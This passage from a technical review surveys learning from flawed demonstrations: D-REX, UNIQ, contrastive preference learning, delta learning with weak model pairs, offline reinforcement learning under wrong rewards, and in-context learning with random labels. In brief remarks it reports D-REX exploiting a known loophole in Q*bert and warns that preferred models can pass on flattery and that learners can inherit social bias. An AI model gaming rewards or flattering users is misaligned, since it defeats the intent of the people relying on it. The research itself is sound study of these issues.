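In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) produced the ranking without a judge. Their method, D-REX, first clones the demonstrator's behavior. It then replaces a growing share of the clone's actions with random ones and assumes that more noise means worse performance, so purely random behavior, though useless to copy, ranks lowest. For the robot tasks, they ran the clone five times at each of twenty noise levels. This turned one demonstration into a hundred ranked runs, which they fed to T-REX.

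D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all but Pong. On a simulated running robot, the demonstration scored 188, the behavior-cloned policy −116 and D-REX 973. Excluding Q*bert, where it exploited a known loophole, D-REX improved on the best Atari demonstration by an average of 39%. These figures come from the best of three training runs.

The researchers also worked out how much can be learned from a comparison. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out every weighting that would rank the pair the other way. A comparison chosen at random rules out half of the remaining weightings on average, so seven would remove about 99% of them. Real comparisons remove fewer because they overlap in the weightings they rule out.

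They also give a condition under which a learner is guaranteed to beat its demonstrator. Let $J^*$ be the best achievable total reward and $J_D$ the demonstrator's. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ a measure of how far the trained policy's behavior is from the best policy's. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The condition is

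$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward error of 0.01, the last term is 2. Even with no other errors, the demonstrator's total must then be more than 2 below the best possible total. Poor demonstrators are easier to beat, but small errors in the learned reward can add up over a long task.

D-REX ranks runs with less noise higher, so it gives credit to whatever becomes rarer as noise increases. If a driver always brakes too late, the clone will too, and added noise will gradually replace late braking with random pedal use. Late braking will then be most common in the top-ranked runs, and the learned reward may favor it. The method can improve on a clumsy demonstrator, but it may also reward the demonstrator's systematic errors.

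### Learning what to avoid

In some tasks the only labeled examples are bad ones, such as recordings of traffic violations. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) trains a policy to behave as differently from these as possible. It looks for a reward that is low on the bad examples and a policy that scores high on it.

Being different from one bad example is not much of a direction, since most ways of not running a red light don't get the car anywhere. UNIQ therefore also uses a larger set of unlabeled runs, some good and some bad. For each action in each situation, it estimates

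$$\frac{\text{share of the bad runs' steps}}{\text{share of the unlabeled runs' steps}}.$$

An action that makes up 6% of the bad steps and 3% of the unlabeled ones has a ratio of 2, which marks it as typical of bad behavior. The method uses these ratios to learn how good each action is, then learns to imitate the unlabeled runs, which include good ones, with more weight on the better actions.

Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ on simulated robots that earn reward for reaching targets and incur costs for unsafe behavior. In one task, where the unlabeled set held 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe runs, UNIQ's average cost was 19, compared with 113 to 123 for five other methods. But its reward was 10, while the others earned 28 to 30. They explain that avoiding the unsafe actions left no high-reward options. On an easier task, UNIQ cut the cost from about 47 to 27 and gave up much less reward.

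One of the other methods learned from preferences, assuming that every unlabeled run was better than every labeled bad one. Most of the unlabeled runs were also unsafe, so most pairs compared two unsafe runs. This method did no better than plain imitation. A pair of bad examples helps only if the ranking reflects a real difference between them.

The same researchers extended avoidance learning in *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025), which again uses unlabeled data and reports better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) combines undesirable demonstrations with expert ones.

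### Preferences as a measure of regret

T-REX first learns a reward, then runs reinforcement learning on it. Contrastive preference learning, introduced by Hejna and colleagues, trains the policy directly. T-REX also assumes that the stretch of behavior a person prefers earned more reward, which can't explain a preference between two failures that both earned none. Contrastive preference learning instead assumes that people prefer the stretch with less *regret*, meaning that its actions fell less far short of the best ones available.

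Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy can expect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the total if it first takes action $a$. The difference,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

is the advantage of the action. Stepping away from a target has a lower advantage than stepping toward it, even if the person or robot never arrives. Regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed.

Learning advantages directly is difficult, but there is a shortcut in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where a policy earns a bonus of strength $\alpha$ for keeping its actions varied. The best policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies

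$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

An action's advantage therefore depends only on how likely the best policy is to take it. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model removes the reward and the advantage from the formula. With a plus sign for the preferred stretch and a minus sign for the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\Big).$$

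Suppose each stretch has two steps, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. The policy gives the actions in the preferred stretch probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the other stretch 0.5 and 0.1. The products are 0.20 and 0.05, so the model predicts that the person will choose the preferred stretch with probability 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. Training raises this probability by making the preferred actions more likely relative to the others. DPO is a special case in which each stretch is a single action and both start from the same state.

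With unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model, minimizing this loss leads to the best policy. With limited data, many policies have the same loss, and some of them favor actions that appear in none of the examples. The comparisons again indicate which way to change the policy but not how far. Hejna and colleagues keep the policy near the data by multiplying the second sum by a number between 0 and 1, so that the loss also falls when both stretches become more likely.

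They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using runs from policies that succeeded about half the time. It consistently did better than cloning only the best runs, which suggests that it learned more than which examples to copy. Comparing each stretch of a run with more of the others helped on all but one task. But the preference labels came from the estimated regret of each stretch, so they fit the method's central assumption.

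Results with 100 or 500 real human preferences were mixed. On one dataset, the method scored 109, compared with 89 for a method that learned a reward first, but on another it scored 48, compared with 72. The researchers suspect that the person who labeled the second dataset followed preset rules, so the labels may not have reflected regret.

### Weak answers paired with weaker ones

In 2024, Jihan Yao and colleagues tested the same idea on language models. They trained the models on pairs of wrong answers, with the one closer to the truth marked as better. This improved performance on tasks such as writing biographies and solving knowledge puzzles. Of the methods they tried for judging which wrong answer was better, asking GPT-4 worked best.

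Geng and colleagues turned such findings into the *delta learning hypothesis*, where "delta" means the quality gap. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$. According to the hypothesis, there are natural preference pairs with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$ for which two things hold:

1. The chosen response is no better than what the model can already produce, so SFT on it hurts or at best doesn't help.
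2. Preference training on the pair makes the model better than the chosen response.

The hypothesis doesn't cover every pair, and how much a model gains depends partly on the size of the gap.

Their first evidence was the comparison at the start of this reference, in which SFT on weak answers hurt Llama-3.1-8B and DPO on the pairs slightly improved it. The answers came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, after the researchers had removed all responses from models that people rated about the same as Llama-3.2-3B or higher. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern, with its score falling from 57.8 to 54.0 after SFT and rising from 57.8 to 59.0 after DPO.

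The gains are small, and the filter was based on the models' ratings, not the quality of individual responses. A low-rated model can still sometimes write an excellent answer, so some chosen responses may have been better than anything Llama would have written. Two further experiments controlled the quality of the examples more tightly.

In the first, quality meant the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 5.9 such sections on average before training.

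| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Sections after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |
| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

The model already wrote more than three sections, and SFT on three-section responses reduced the number. Using DPO to prefer three sections to two raised it to 81. Reversing the pairs lowered it, and pairs without a gap barely changed it, so the increase came from the direction of the comparison and not from DPO itself.

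The size of the jump is also a warning, because after training the model turned nearly every word into a heading. This counts as success if more headings are always better, but someone who preferred three sections to two is unlikely to want 81. The pairs taught the model to add headings without indicating how many were too many.

The second experiment used pairs of answers that differed in general quality. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer 50,000 prompts and paired each answer with one from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. The chosen answers were the 8B model's own, so they contained nothing beyond its current ability. SFT on them lowered its average score from 63.9 to 62.7. DPO on the pairs raised the average to 64.3, with gains on seven of eight tests, while DPO on reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn from the difference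 in quality itself, though the gain was only 0.4 points.

### Replacing strong supervision

A larger test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had finished SFT but not preference training. In the usual recipe for preference training, strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters, answer 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used model size as the only sign of quality, taking every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from the next smaller model in the same family.

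| Preference data | Average of the chosen model | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best small pair slightly outperformed the original data on the average of eleven tests. When the starting model was OLMo-2-7B-SFT instead, the same pair raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's original preference data raised it to 54.8.

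The averages make the small models look weaker than they were on some tests. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems, about twice Tülu's 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 on that test could be partly due to learning from better answers. Learning from better answers doesn't explain other results. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2 on school mathematics problems, below Tülu's 76.0, yet training Tülu to prefer the weaker model's answers to even weaker ones raised Tülu's score to 79.8.

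A smaller model sometimes gives a better answer than a larger one, so labeling pairs by model size gets some of them wrong. GPT-4o agreed with the size labels on 80.5% of pairs. Relabeling the pairs by GPT-4o's judgments gave an average of 62.9, about the same as the 63.4 from the size labels, so a mostly correct order was enough, as it was with the ranked Atari runs.

The developers of Olmo 3 used delta learning for the DPO stage of their reasoning models, pairing answers from Qwen3-32B with answers from Qwen3-0.6B. They still treated the larger model's answers as better, but they did not restrict themselves to weak models. Their work therefore shows that the method is useful in practice, but does not test whether weak answers are enough. A preferred model's answers can also pass on habits that nobody meant to teach, such as its style or a tendency to flatter.

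### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each input $x$ is a list of random numbers. Its correct class is 1 if the weighted sum $\langle \theta^*, x\rangle$ is positive and 0 otherwise, where the vector $\theta^*$ contains the weights. The student has its own weight vector, $\theta_0$, and the two teachers have $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, where $c$ stands for chosen and $r$ for rejected.

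Each model's accuracy depends only on its alignment with the truth, which is the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$. The accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, so a model with alignment 1 is always right and a model with alignment 0 does no better than guessing. A student with alignment 0.8 is right about 80% of the time. Teachers with alignments 0.3 and 0.1 are much worse, at about 60% and 53%.

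Training makes the better teacher's label more likely and the worse teacher's label less likely. When the teachers agree, these two changes cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. If all vectors have length 1, the student moves on average in the direction $v = \theta_c - \theta_r$. The student's alignment then starts to change at the rate

$$\kappa = \langle v, \theta^*\rangle - \alpha_0 \langle v, \theta_0\rangle.$$

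The first term is the movement toward the truth. The second subtracts the part that only makes the student's vector longer without turning it. Splitting each vector into a part along $\theta^*$ and a part at right angles to it, which is its error, gives

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 s,$$

where $s$ is the overlap between the student's error and the difference between the teachers' errors. It is positive if the chosen teacher shares more of the student's error than the rejected one does. In the example, $\kappa = 0.2 \times 0.36 - 0.8s = 0.072 - 0.8s$.

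| Overlap $s$ | $\kappa$ | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.112 | improves |
| 0 | 0.072 | improves |
| 0.05 | 0.032 | improves slowly |
| 0.09 | 0 | no initial change |
| 0.15 | −0.048 | gets worse |

According to the theorem, training improves the student with high probability if $\kappa$ is positive, the number of dimensions is large enough, and training stops at the right time. The formula depends on the teachers' own level only through the gap $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$ and the overlap.

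The overlap is usually small when there are many dimensions, because two unrelated directions are almost at right angles. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, $\kappa$ is positive for about 86% of teacher pairs in the example with 100 dimensions, and for more than 99.9% with 1,000. Geng and colleagues give a more cautious guarantee that, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of pairs of 70% and 60% accurate teachers will help a student that is 80% accurate.

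But the improvement can be tiny. If all the errors in the example are unrelated, the student's alignment rises at best from 0.800 to 0.802, which adds about a tenth of a percentage point to its accuracy. Training beyond that point makes the student copy the teachers' errors, and with unlimited training its accuracy would fall to about 55%.

The gain is much larger when the teachers make the same mistakes, because subtracting one from the other removes the errors they share. If both teachers err in exactly the same direction, and the student's errors are unrelated to theirs, the student's alignment can reach 0.98, which gives an accuracy of about 94%. This is a reason to pair two models from the same family, as the Tülu experiment did. But such a pair can't correct a misconception that the student shares with both teachers, because the two answers don't differ on it.

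The formula also shows when a model can learn from its own answers, as Llama-3.1-8B did. If the student is its own chosen teacher, $\kappa = \alpha_0 \cos(\theta_0, \theta_r) - \alpha_r$. Suppose the student's alignment is 0.8 and its smaller sibling's is 0.5. For $\kappa$ to be positive, the cosine between the two models must exceed 0.625, but it would be 0.4 if their errors were unrelated. The sibling has to make many of the student's mistakes more strongly, so that moving away from the sibling also moves the student away from its own mistakes.

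## Third view: bad data describe the world and a reward supplies the goal

The methods in the previous section use a ranking of examples to determine which behavior is better. Offline reinforcement learning uses a reward instead, so even random behavior can be useful if it shows what actions lead to. The data consist of *transitions*, each recording a state $s$, an action $a$, the reward $r$ that followed and the next state $s'$.

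Much of the demand for such methods comes from settings where trial and error is too dangerous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a robot can't crash thousands of times and a hospital can't try arbitrary treatments. But old records may exist for both, and these can contain anything from expert work to random behavior.

### Joining the good parts of poor runs

Most offline methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. They go through the recorded transitions again and again and apply the update

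$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The maximum separates this from imitation. It values an action by the best continuation, even if most recorded runs continued badly.

Suppose a robot starts one run at A, moves to B and falls down the stairs. It starts another at C, moves to B and reaches its charger, which earns a reward of 1. No run goes from A to the charger. With $\gamma = 0.9$, turning toward the charger at B is worth 1 and turning toward the stairs is worth 0. Moving from A to B is therefore worth 0.9, although the only run that did so ended badly. The learned policy goes from A to B and on to the charger, while a policy cloned from the two runs would fall down the stairs half the time. Researchers call this *stitching*, because the learned policy joins parts of different runs.

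Stitching can also work when the goal is set only after training, though not with every method. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained six methods on reward-free recordings of a dot moving between two rooms, then tested whether each could get the dot to a target in the other room. When they left every run that passed through the door out of the training data, the success rate of cloning fell from 86% to 8%. The rates for three reinforcement-learning methods that take the target as an input fell from around 90% or more to between 15% and 26%, and the rate for a planner that predicts the results of actions fell from 80% to 34%. Only HILP, which learns a map of how many steps separate any two states, stayed at 100%.

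The planner and HILP also held up best as random runs replaced good ones. Reversing one sign in the planner's objective made the dot avoid a place instead of seeking it, using the same description of the world and no retraining.

### Actions nobody tried

The update takes a maximum over all actions, including any that never appear in the data, and a neural network's estimates for those are only guesses. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) gives an example from factory scheduling. The data show that putting a job on machine 1 costs 3 and putting it on machine 2 costs 5, but nobody used machine 3. The network may estimate that machine 3 is the best choice when it is the worst. An offline learner can't correct this error by trying machine 3, as a learner that could act would, and the update spreads the error to every state that leads to the one where the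 choice is made.

The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means giving low estimates to actions with little or no data. In a simple version, the learner subtracts a penalty that shrinks with $n(s,a)$, the number of times action $a$ appears in state $s$, such as $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$. An action with an average reward of 0.6 over four trials then counts as 0.1, and one with an average of 0.4 over a hundred trials counts as 0.3, so the learner picks the well-tested action. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used method, has a similar effect because it lowers the estimated values of actions in general and raises those of the recorded ones. Other methods penalize the policy for moving away from the recorded behavior.

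### An error that stays and an error that shrinks

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, derived limits on the error of each approach. The error is the difference between the expected total reward of the best policy and that of the learned one. They assume that no run can earn more than 1 in total, as in a task that either succeeds or fails. The limits depend on five quantities:

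- $|S|$ is the number of states.
- $N$ is the number of transitions in the data.
- $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100.
- $C^*$ measures how well the data cover the best policy. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of the best policy's steps that take action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ the share of the data's steps that do so. Then $C^*$ is the smallest number for which $d^*(s,a) \le C^*\mu(s,a)$ everywhere. It equals 1 if the data come from the best policy.
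- $\iota$ is a factor that grows only slowly, with logarithms of the other quantities.

Leaving out constant factors, the two bounds are

$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H\iota}{N}, \qquad \text{offline learning: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H\iota}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H\iota}{N}.$$

The term $(C^*-1)H/2$ doesn't contain $N$, so more data can't reduce it. With unlimited data, a clone reproduces the recorded behavior exactly, including its mistakes, and a longer task gives it more chances to make them. The other term for cloning covers states missing from the data. Both terms for offline learning shrink as $N$ grows, because the learner can use the rewards to identify which recorded actions were mistakes.

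The table uses 50 states and a horizon of 100, and sets $\iota$ and the constants to 1. A $C^*$ of 1.01 means everything the best policy does appears in the data at least 99% as often as it would in perfect data.

| Transitions ($N$) | Cloning, $C^*=1$ | Cloning, $C^*=1.01$ | Offline learning, $C^*=1.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
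| 100,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.50 | 0.007 |

Since no run earns more than 1, a bound of 1 or above guarantees nothing. As data are added, the offline learning bound keeps falling, while the cloning bound stops at 0.5. With much worse data, such as $C^* = 20$, the cloning bound guarantees nothing, but offline learning needs only about twenty times as many transitions as it would with perfect data.

Cloning has the advantage when the expert data are perfect. Kumar and colleagues prove that without further assumptions no method can guarantee an error below about $|S|H/N$ on such data, and cloning achieves that error apart from logarithmic factors. Both formulas are upper limits, so a smaller limit for one method doesn't prove that it will do better on a particular task.

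### When noisy data beat expert data

Expert recordings rarely show how to recover from a mistake. A model trained to copy them can drift into states the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow. This becomes more likely as the task gets longer. Noisy recordings contain both mistakes and recoveries, and the rewards let the learner tell them apart.

Kumar and colleagues show that if noisy data cover the best policy's states well enough, the bound for offline learning can grow with the square root of the task's length, $\sqrt{H}$, while the bound for cloning an expert grows with $H$. Making a task a hundred times longer would then multiply the offline learning bound by 10 and the cloning bound by 100. But to get the $\sqrt{H}$ rate, they choose a coverage threshold that makes one term of the bound about $\sqrt{H}$, which is above the maximum reward of 1, so the result is more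 useful as a guide to how the methods scale than as a guarantee.

They also explain why the type of task matters. In an open room, a robot can take many routes to a doorway, and its exact action matters only at the doorway. Rewards let a learner quickly find good enough actions in the open room, so it can beat a clone even when the data are near-expert. This advantage disappears on a cliff path, where any wrong step is fatal.

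They gave cloning and CQL equal amounts of data in experiments with a simulated robot arm. The expert data came from a script. The noisy data came from a noisy version of that script and included failed attempts. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
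| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

On every task, switching from expert to noisy data helped more than switching from cloning to CQL. In a small grid world, the advantage of offline learning over cloning also grew as the researchers mixed in more data from a random policy.

Without careful tuning, CQL did no better overall than cloning on the expert data, scoring 22.8%, 20.0% and 12.3% on the three tasks. Even with tuning, it did worse than cloning on human demonstrations of opening a door, scoring 79% against cloning's 86%.

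Noise alone isn't enough either. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blended a known best policy with the output of a random network. On fairly simple tasks with low to moderate noise, cloning and implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method, only matched the blended policy.

People often don't know how good their data are. *Expert or not?* (Asadulaev, Karray and Takac, 2025) proposes a score that can be computed before training a policy and measures how far the recorded behavior is from a random policy's. Adding the score to the training objective, to push the learned policy away from random behavior, also improved results.

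### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that wrong rewards often don't produce the wrong behavior we would expect if the reward supplied the goal. They kept the recorded states and actions but replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. Policies trained on these rewards often beat behavior cloning, and sometimes beat policies trained on the true rewards.

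They explain the result with a grid world that contains a key and a pool of lava. The agent gets a reward of 1 for touching the key and −1 for touching the lava. Recordings stop early if the agent touches the lava and otherwise run until a time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever, so the data cover its whole future.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect of pessimism. Suppose the learner plans 20 steps ahead and expects −1 for every step the data don't cover. The lava ends a run after 4 steps, the time limit ends it after 12, and a run that reaches the key covers all 20. The last four columns show the total the learner expects under each set of labels.

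| Behavior | Steps covered | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward, on average | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the lava | 4 | −17 | −16 | −14 | −15 |
| Wander until time runs out | 12 | −8 | −8 | −2 | −8 |
| Reach the key and stay | 20 | 1 | 0 | 10 | −1 |

Reaching the key scores highest in every column. With negated rewards, reaching the lava gives +1 and reaching the key gives −1, but these rewards are small compared with the penalty for 16 uncovered steps. In the researchers' own grid world, all three wrong rewards led to the same policy, which reached the key. Cloning failed because it also copied the bad runs.

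Li and colleagues call the learner's tendency to stay within the data over the long term a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately maximizes whatever reward it receives, subject to the constraint that the policy never leaves the data. The data have a *positive bias* if every policy that stays within them and is best under a wrong reward is also nearly best under the true reward. A pessimistic learner can therefore succeed if either the reward is right or the data have this bias.

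Data can have a positive bias without good demonstrations, because bad runs end sooner, as in the grid world, or because a supervisor steps in before an accident. Data from a perfect expert also have this bias, since the only way to stay within the data is to follow the expert. But the bias can disappear if the expert very occasionally does something terrible. A model that imitates the expert would rarely repeat it, while a learner with a wrong reward might choose it every time.

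### Scores with true and false rewards

The main experiments used simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The hopper has one leg and the walker has two, and both must move forward without falling, because a fall ends the episode. The cheetah only has to run, and its episodes always last 1,000 steps. The random datasets come from untrained policies, and *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes them as the most challenging setting. The table shows results for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic method, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

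| Robot and source of data | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, untrained policy | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many stages of training | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, half-trained policy | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Cheetah, half-trained and expert policies | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

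With the half-trained hopper's data, all three wrong rewards beat the true one. The runs in that dataset lasted 457 steps on average, while policies trained with wrong rewards kept the hopper upright for nearly the full 1,000. The data from many stages of training contain more ways to stay upright, some of them slow, so a good reward mattered more. The cheetah can't fall, so good runs in its data don't last longer than bad ones, and wrong rewards did worse than cloning.

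The most surprising result comes from the hopper's random data. The recorded runs lasted 22 steps on average, but a policy trained on them with negated rewards stayed upright for 959. Its score of 30.5 is still far below an expert's, and much of it may come from not falling, since the true reward includes a bonus for every step upright.

The comparison with the true reward is also less fair than it looks. For the wrong rewards, the researchers deleted the transitions in which the robot fell, so that falling counted as leaving the data. When they did the same with the true reward, its score on the random data rose from 5.6 to 18.8. They also used the true score to tune the degree of pessimism separately for each set of labels. The wrong labels contained no useful information about the task, but the researchers' goal still influenced the results through the deletions and the tuning.

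Less suitable methods failed with the wrong rewards. On the half-trained walker's data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward but between 1 and 15 with the wrong ones. But on data from expert walkers and cheetahs, all five methods in the study reached about expert level with any reward, as the theory predicts.

Li and colleagues also tested 15 robot-arm tasks. Each dataset had ten runs of a working script and a hundred runs of the same script with noise. On a reaching task, cloning succeeded 59% of the time and ATAC succeeded 81% to 83% of the time with wrong rewards. On a drawer-opening task, cloning reached 88% and ATAC 35% to 69%. The researchers changed the simulator so that a run ended when the robot reached its goal, and they marked that ending as permanent success. Without this change, successes and failures would all have lasted 500 steps, and the data would generally have had no positive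 bias.

Trainers can use the effect deliberately by choosing what to leave in the data. In a set of safety tasks, the researchers removed every unsafe transition and trained ordinary offline methods on the rest. These often performed about as well as methods designed for safety. But on tasks that involved moving in a circle, the policies' safety violations were about two to six times the permitted level.

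The survival instinct depends on a fixed dataset, so it doesn't directly explain why random rewards have improved some language models, which generate their own answers during training.

### When random data are the best data

Random data usually produce the worst policies on standard benchmarks, but Van Remmerden and colleagues found the opposite in factory scheduling. The task is to assign the steps of many jobs to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. They built datasets using simple dispatching rules, a genetic algorithm (a search method that improves schedules by recombining them), and random choices, then trained a pessimistic offline method on each. The table shows how much longer, in percent, the resulting schedules took than the best known ones.

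| Source of data | Source's own best result | Cloning | Offline learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 14.1 | 29.1 | 12.3 |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.7 | 13.9 | 13.1 |
| Rules and genetic algorithm | 6.7 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Random choices | 28.2 | 21.9 | 10.7 |

The offline learner did best with random data, but the genetic algorithm's own schedules were still better. The learned policy beat them only when it produced a hundred schedules and kept the best, which reduced its figure to 5.9%. Random data also had only a modest advantage over the other sources. When the researchers trained on the smallest problems alone, random data gave 11.6% and the other sources 11.9%.

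Random choices helped because they covered 7.7 times as many distinct combinations of state and action as the dispatching rules did. Across the datasets, wider coverage correlated strongly with better results (0.95), while the quality of the recorded schedules had almost no relation to the results. IQL, which doesn't estimate values for actions outside the data, did worst with random data. This suggests that wide coverage helps mainly by correcting guesses about untried actions.

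Scheduling has two features that most robot tasks and games lack. Each step has an accurate reward, because the delay it adds to the finish is known immediately. Every run also has the same number of steps, so a random policy reaches late states as often as a good one. When the researchers gave every delay the same penalty of −1, results with random data worsened from 11.6% to 20.5%. Results with the genetic algorithm's data worsened less, from 11.9% to 17.6%.

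This fits what Li and colleagues found with the hopper. Data with wide coverage give a learner more to choose from, which helps when the reward is accurate and hurts when it isn't. Narrow data from sensible runs limit how good the policy can become, but they also limit the harm from a wrong reward.

### Coverage that works against the goal

The scheduling experiments also show that missing data can lead to worse schedules even when the reward is right. The researchers gave each recorded run a 10% chance of ending at every step, which removed most of the late states. The learned schedules went from 11.6% to 39.1% above the best known schedules when the training data were random, and from 11.9% to 27.4% when the data came from dispatching rules.

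Coverage can also lead a learner away from the goal. Suppose the grid-world recordings stop as soon as the agent touches the key, without marking this as a success. If the agent reaches it at step 7, the learner expects a reward of 1 and then 13 uncovered steps, for a total of −12. Wandering still totals −8, so the learner avoids the key even though its reward is correct. Weaker pessimism could fix this case, but it would also make the learner rely more on guesses about untried actions.

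Li and colleagues warn that a policy trained on data biased against the user's intention can fail even with the right reward. They add that offline learners can pick up social biases in their data, and that changing the reward labels may not remove them. For example, if a bank has never lent to people in some neighborhood, its records contain no evidence of whether they would have repaid, and a pessimistic learner will keep refusing them loans.

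## Fourth view: examples switch on what the model can already do

The robots and schedulers in the previous section learned their tasks from scratch, using only the data and the reward. A language model has already been pretrained on millions of reviews, sums and arguments. In the fourth view, an example mainly selects which of the model's existing abilities it uses. The model takes the task, the format and the way of working from the example and supplies the content itself, so a wrong example may work nearly as well as a right one.

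### Random labels in prompts

This view came from experiments on *in-context learning*, where a model sees a few examples in its prompt and performs a task without any change to its parameters. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put 16 labeled examples in each prompt and compared correct labels with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labeled "negative". They tested models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models.

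Even labels that were always wrong usually did little harm. In three of four comparisons, they preserved 92% to 100% of the benefit of having examples. In the fourth, a 6-billion-parameter model called GPT-J lost nearly 10% on classification tasks. Other changes often lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels from texts.

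One explanation, which Min and colleagues cite, treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference about which familiar task the prompt contains. The probability of a task $T$ after $n$ examples is

$$P(T \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(T) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i, y_i \mid T).$$

Suppose an ideal learner assigns probabilities to two tasks, labeling reviews by sentiment and doing the same with the labels swapped. It starts with the ordinary task a million times as likely, and assumes that 10% of the labels are mistakes under either task. Each label that contradicts the sentiment then multiplies the odds of the swapped task by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each label that matches it divides them by 9. With random labels these factors roughly cancel, so the learner keeps labeling by sentiment. If every label is flipped, seven examples are enough to make the swapped task more likely, and the learner starts swapping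 its labels too.

### Wrong examples in instruction tuning

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, asked the same question about training instead of prompts. They studied instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks with written instructions so that it can handle new ones. Each instruction contained a worked example, and in one version the example's answer was wrong. Models trained on up to 50 items per task did almost equally well with right and wrong examples. With 200 items per task, they did slightly better with right ones.

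The wrong answers appeared only in the instructions, while the answers the model learned to produce were correct. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to disregard a bad example, which is easier than learning something good from one. When wrong examples appeared in the instructions at test time, performance fell, mostly on analogy tasks.

Much of the benefit of training came from learning the answer format. Training on one item per task raised the share of classification answers in a valid format from 27% to 97%. Accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%, close to the 42.6% scored by guessing at random among the permitted answers.

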